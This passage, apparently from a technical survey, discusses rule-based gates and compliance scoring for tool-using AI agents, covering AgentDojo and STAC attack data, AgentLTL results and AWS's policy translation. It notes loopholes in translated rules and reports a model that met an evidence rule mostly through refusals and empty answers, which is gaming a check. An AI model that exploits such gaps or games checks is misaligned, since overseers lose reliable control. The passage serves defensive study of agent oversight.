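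They also labelled 54 tools by hand. The corrected keyword search agreed with 47 of these labels but missed a third of the tools that send data out. Replacing the keyword labels with the hand-made ones raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised alarms on harmless runs from 29.3% to 43.9%. The keyword version had looked more precise partly because it missed risky tools.

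A gate has far fewer tools than a benchmark collection, so its operator can write the table by hand. The gate should refuse any tool missing from the table.

### The fields a trace needs

Explicit approvals occur in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and in 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections records clock times. Kekatos and colleagues could test rules with time limits only on logs that they wrote themselves. They propose twelve fields for each event. Besides the tool and the action, these are:

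| Field | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|
| timestamp | the one-hour limit, a sliding cap |
| approval_id | an approval that works once |
| recipient, object | whether an approval covers this payee or this file |
| source, trust_domain | whether an account number came from a lookup or an e-mail |
| session_id, actor | limits per session, rules about who approved |
| state_before, state_after | a rule that only pending orders can be cancelled |

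The list has no field for the amount, so it isn't enough to check the payment rule or the spending cap. The trace should contain every argument, in canonical form. It also needs the kind of event, a request number and the gate's decision. Without these, an auditor can't tell whether a payment went through, failed or never left the gate.

Even a complete record may lack the events needed to test a rule. Searching the users' messages in STAC for words of permission raised the number of chains with an approval from 6 to 39, but only 3 of these had one before the harmful step. In τ-bench, where users answer the agent's proposals, they gave permission before the agent changed data in 46.5% to 65.4% of runs, depending on the domain and model. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks, which would allow a proper test of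 the payment rule.

### AgentLTL: a score for whole procedures

Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules to score finished runs, intervene in live ones and train a model. Their language, AgentLTL, is a fragment of first-order LTL. Its simplest formulas are tests on calls, such as `CalledWith(search, {q: "foo"})`, and rule writers can add their own yes-or-no functions. Temporal operators combine these tests, and quantifiers range over finite lists taken from the trace, such as the files the agent read.

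Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules).

With three rules weighted 5, 3 and 2, a run that breaks only the last one scores 0.8, even if that is the payment rule and money went to the wrong person. The score is useful for comparing models, but a gate has to act on the verdict for each rule.

The benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure, including loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty. The tools have neutral names and do simple arithmetic, so a program can compute a reference run and derive the rules from it. Each model made 360 runs in each setting. "Warn" blocks a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the agent repeats it. "Stop" also ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

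| Model | No intervention | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Across the seven models, warnings raised average compliance from 0.76 to 0.85, but they raised the average share of correct answers by only about 2 percentage points. Elkoussy and Perez write that stopping was the worst setting for four models, but in their figures it was the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi).

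Most violations concerned the order of calls. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Some of these violations may be harmless, because rules derived from a single reference run also count other workable orders as violations. In a payment procedure, an expert would have to decide which orders matter.

The training used 300 simplified tasks and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for correct answers, and a quarter for closeness to the reference run.

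| Test | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| two kinds of procedure absent from training | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| new tool names | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| full benchmark | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branches. Since training also rewarded correct answers, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the rules. A trained model still breaks rules, so it needs the gate as much as before.

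Another of their experiments shows that an answer can satisfy a rule because it contains nothing to check. In 1,917 runs, agents answered questions about program code, and the rule required every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. After Qwen3.5-397B was prompted to answer only from evidence, the share of its answers that satisfied the rule rose from zero to 3.7%. Nearly all of the newly compliant answers were incorrect, and most were refusals, which contain no names to check.

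### Rules that a language model writes

Companies usually write their policies in prose, and AWS offers a tool that translates them into Dogwood. According to AWS, a language model splits the policy document into individual rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest. A compiler then checks that each translation is well formed and uses only names from the tool definitions. If it finds errors, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

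AWS warns that this check doesn't confirm that a policy matches its author's intent. AWS gives six worked examples but no accuracy rate, and short traces cast doubt on some of the examples.

- The bank's document forbids transfers unless the caller's identity was verified for the same account within 15 minutes. The translation is a permit, so another permit for the same tool can bypass it.
- Refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval for the charge within the past 30 minutes. The translation follows the sentence, so two refunds of $600 on the same charge can use one approval. The bank may not have wanted that.
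- A limit of $2,500 becomes `amount <= 2500`. If the tool counts in cents, the limit is $25.

The rules the tool can't translate need as much attention as its translations. For example, Dogwood has no function for the day of the week, so it can't express a ban on weekend transfers. AWS returns such rules in a separate list. If nobody reads that list, the company using the tool may wrongly believe the gate enforces its whole policy.

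Translated rules also need tests on realistic tasks. Winston and colleagues found the gaps in their translated airline policy only by running a benchmark.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer service, available in preview, in which a language model drafts rules from documents and tool-call logs. The service flags conflicts and shows which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before a team accepts it. This can reveal a rule that is too strict. To find a rule that is too weak, the team also needs traces of forbidden behaviour, because harmful calls that the rule misses won't appear among the blocked calls. A model that drafts rules from logs may also treat an old violation as normal practice and permit it.

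The policy's owner should write the expected traces from the original sentence, before reading the generated rule. If the same model writes both the rule and its tests, it can misread the sentence the same way in both, and the wrong rule will pass.
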